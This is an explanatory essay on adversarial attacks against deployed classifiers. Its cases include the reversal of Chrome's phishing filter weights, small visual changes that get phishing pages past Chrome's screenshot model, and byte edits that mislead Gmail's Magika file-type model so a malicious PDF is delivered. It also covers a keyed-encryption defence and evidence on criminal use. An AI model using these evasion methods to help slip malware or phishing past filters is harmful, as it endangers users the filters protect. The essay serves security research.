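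Some surrogates started from public weights trained on all of ImageNet. On objects, this pretraining made the surrogate's wrong label appear about 2 percentage points more often, but made the correct label disappear about 2 points less often. On faces, it increased both rates by 1 to 2 points. These effects are much smaller than the differences between services. They are also weak evidence about the danger of popular models, because there was no reason to think the services used those weights.

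One of the more effective methods used random noise instead of gradients. Mao and colleagues randomly moved every colour value up or down by a tenth of its range, trying up to 1,000 patterns until one fooled the surrogate. The images fooled Google 39.1 per cent of the time, Baidu 36.7, Alibaba 25.4 and AWS 16.5. An attacker may not need a surrogate. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) reports success rates of about 100 per cent against image detectors on five major cloud platforms, using attacks based on image processing.

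Laboratory studies of attacks that query the target had reported success rates above 95 per cent with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, a 2025 workshop paper, tested such attacks directly on cloud services and found them less effective. Another version of the paper, *Distributed Black-box Attack* (2022), gives two reasons. Services such as Google Cloud Vision accept JPEG images, whose compression can remove part of the attacker's alteration, and they reject images with invalid colour values, which some attacks produce while estimating gradients.

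Compression can also weaken attacks prepared offline, although in Belousov and colleagues' tests it did little against an attack designed to survive processing. The low averages from 2022 are also a poor guide to newer systems, because by October 2026 the best transfer attack on closed multimodal models succeeded about two-thirds of the time.

### Models copied from a browser

An attacker doesn't need to guess the model if the product contains a copy of it. Liang, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, studied the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser. Phishing pages imitate real websites to steal passwords and other data. The filter gave each page a score

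$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{L}}{1+e^{L}}$$

where $L$ is the total weight of the rules that the page triggers. Chrome treated pages that scored below 0.5 as legitimate and checked the others with Google's servers.

Liang and colleagues extracted all 2,130 rules and their weights from Chromium, the development version of Chrome. Google had hidden the words and other features in the rules by storing only their cryptographic hashes. But anyone can hash a list of likely words and look for matches. The researchers recovered 81 per cent of the features this way within about a dozen hours, which let them reconstruct 84.8 per cent of the rules completely.

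One of the rules had a weight of −1.27. Suppose a phishing page has an $L$ of 1, which gives it a score of 0.73. If the attacker adds the features that trigger this rule in full, $L$ falls to −0.27 and the score to 0.43, so Chrome doesn't check the page with Google's servers. By adding and removing features in this way, Liang and colleagues got all 100 of their real phishing pages past the filter.

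Google later added a neural network that examines a screenshot of the page. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) copied this network from the browser's memory. It was stored in a compact format that does not support gradients, so they rebuilt it in one that does. They then made small visual changes to 135 phishing pages that the network had detected, and all of them got past it. After the researchers added lightweight defences, the network detected most of the altered pages again. They also found that the 2016 method still worked on the older filter.

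These results show how much an attacker gains from having a product's exact weights, but they don't show how easily an attacker could guess them. Products that contain their own models are common, and many developers do little to protect those models. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 study of mobile apps, which found that the models had no protection in 41 per cent of apps that used machine learning models.

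### A public model inside Gmail

The closest real example of the attack that Inkawhich and colleagues described involves Gmail. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Magika, a small neural network that identifies a file's type. The researchers worked at Google and Google DeepMind and had Gmail's permission. Gmail used Magika to decide which specialised scanner should check an attachment, because running every scanner on every file would be too slow. A malicious PDF misidentified as a Windows program, for example, would go to the wrong scanner and might pass.

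Google had published Magika's weights and had announced that Gmail used the model. Nasr and colleagues therefore only had to guess whether Gmail used the same version. They sent several files through Gmail, saw that it behaved like the public model, and used the public weights to prepare their attack.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. The attacker looks in those parts for bytes that can change without breaking the file, such as those in comments, and uses gradients to choose which to alter. On seven common file formats, changing 13 bytes misled Magika 90 per cent of the time.

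Getting a malicious file through Gmail took more than fooling Magika. Gmail blocks files whose names end in `.exe` and appears to send files ending in `.pdf` to the PDF scanner however Magika classifies them. Nasr and colleagues chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs did not recognise. They removed its extension to avoid these rules and altered the file to evade simpler file-type checks. Gmail then delivered it to a second account they controlled. The file still opened correctly on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but on some other systems the attacker would have to persuade the victim to restore the extension. This proof of concept does not show how often the whole attack would succeed.

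The researchers then looked for a way to protect Gmail. When they retrained Magika from different random starting weights, attacks that changed 10 bytes succeeded 35 per cent of the time instead of 90, but an attacker could recover most of the loss by training several surrogates. They also tried training a private model on attacks against the public one, much as PubDef does. Training against 10-byte attacks lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99 to 97 per cent, and training against 15-byte attacks lowered it below 90. Attacks that changed more bytes than those used in training still succeeded almost every time. PubDef's good results on small photographs may therefore not carry over to other kinds of data.

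The defence they chose scrambles the file before the model reads it. It encrypts each 16-byte block with a secret key and one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten rounds. Changing one byte alters several others in ways that depend on the key. The private model learns to classify the scrambled data. More rounds would make it much less accurate. Even an attacker who trained 512 surrogates with different keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time. An attacker who obtained the key and the private weights could still get past the defence.

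Google has added this defence to Gmail, so Gmail's model no longer matches the public one. Before that, Gmail met almost every condition in Inkawhich and colleagues' argument. The exception was that an attacker did not need to guess the model from its popularity, because Google had said which one Gmail used.

### Whether criminals use these methods

Apruzzese and colleagues make the strongest case that criminals rarely use gradient-based attacks. In August 2022 they searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In slides for a 2023 conference, they report finding no evidence that any real incident had involved adversarial examples.

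They also examined phishing pages that had confused a security company's commercial detector in July 2022. The detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about half of them to find 100 that looked like deliberate attempts at evasion. The attackers had restyled the impersonated company's name on 25 pages, blurred its logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades, and don't need a model to carry them out.

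In a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that computing an adversarial example is less expensive than building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious common mark. He also asked why a company should prioritize adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already get through.

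A 2021 competition to evade seven phishing detectors showed how much skilled labour an attack can take. The winning team needed only 320 queries, but two people worked over 42 days. The third-place team, which had one member, used 608 queries and finished by day 12. Both teams relied mainly on their knowledge of web pages.

Large services also have other defences. Facebook checks for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual patterns of activity, and finally examines the content. The image classifiers that researchers usually attack are part of this last check. A spammer must get past all four checks, and usually can't tell which one blocked an attempt.

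Other researchers agree that published attacks can overstate the danger. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real attacks, mainly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some, academics had attacked a real product, but it was unclear who would do so maliciously. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on systems that detect network intrusions, also says there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection.

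This evidence is weaker than it looks for products built on public models. The phishing detector was closed, so criminals could not have computed its gradients directly. The researchers also looked only at pages the detector was uncertain about, so they would have missed any gradient attack that could have made it confident a phishing page was legitimate. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that it is extremely difficult to tell from a page whether its author used gradients. They answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" in their slides to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

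Public weights also change how much effort an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues accept that an adversarial attack is rarely the easiest way for a criminal to reach a goal. But they argue that misleading Magika, which they did by adapting a published algorithm, was easier than disguising malware from a specialised scanner. Berlin's point about engineering costs can also favour the attacker when many products contain the same model, because one tool may then work on all of them. AI coding tools have made such a tool easier to build, although they also make it easier to produce phishing pages with blurred logos.

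Extra layers also do little to help if the model under attack determines whether the later ones run. In Gmail, fooling Magika sent the file to the wrong scanner. In Chrome, a low score meant Google's servers never checked the page. Facebook's layers are harder to avoid this way because they examine accounts and behaviour as well as content.

The sceptics are probably right about most crime so far, but their argument is least reassuring for a product that uses a public model unchanged and relies on it to choose which inputs get checked more closely.

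### What concentration offers defenders

Using the same model in many products also has security advantages, because researchers can test it once and warn everyone who uses it. The public release of Magika made Gmail easier to attack, but it also let researchers study a model in real use, which Nasr and colleagues count as a benefit.

Tests on widely used models are also more informative than tests on models that researchers train for themselves. *SecurityNet* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected 910 public image classifiers and found that attacks and defences can behave quite differently on them than on researchers' own models, which are often less accurate. In well-known papers on two kinds of attack, the researchers' models for the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 averaged 69.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.5 per cent for the public models. *SecurityNet* concentrated on stolen models,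 leaks of training data and backdoors, so its results do not show whether popular models resist evasion better.

A central hub can also scan every file it distributes, but scanning for backdoors is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues ran the detector Neural Cleanse on public models that they assumed were clean. It raised false alarms for 20.9 per cent of the models trained on CIFAR-10 and 13.7 per cent of those trained on photographs of house numbers. Two other methods, which check inputs instead of whole models, raised none. Backdoor scans also do not prevent evasion.

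The remaining advantage is that a publisher can fix a model once for everyone, but whether the fix reaches a product depends on how the product loads the model. A program that requests the latest version can get the fix with its next download, while one that specifies an exact commit or runs from a stored copy keeps the old weights. Developers who have fine-tuned the model or trained a head on it may also have to repeat that training on the fixed version.

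Chrome can deliver fixes easily because it regularly fetches updated versions of its phishing model from Google. But the 2016 attack still worked on the older filter seven years later, so those updates had not provided an effective fix.

Gmail's fix was effective, but Google could not protect other Magika users by publishing the new model, because the defence depends on keeping the key and weights secret. Nasr and colleagues released the code instead. To get the same protection, other users have to train a private version with their own key, and they have to find suitable data because Google's training data are not public.
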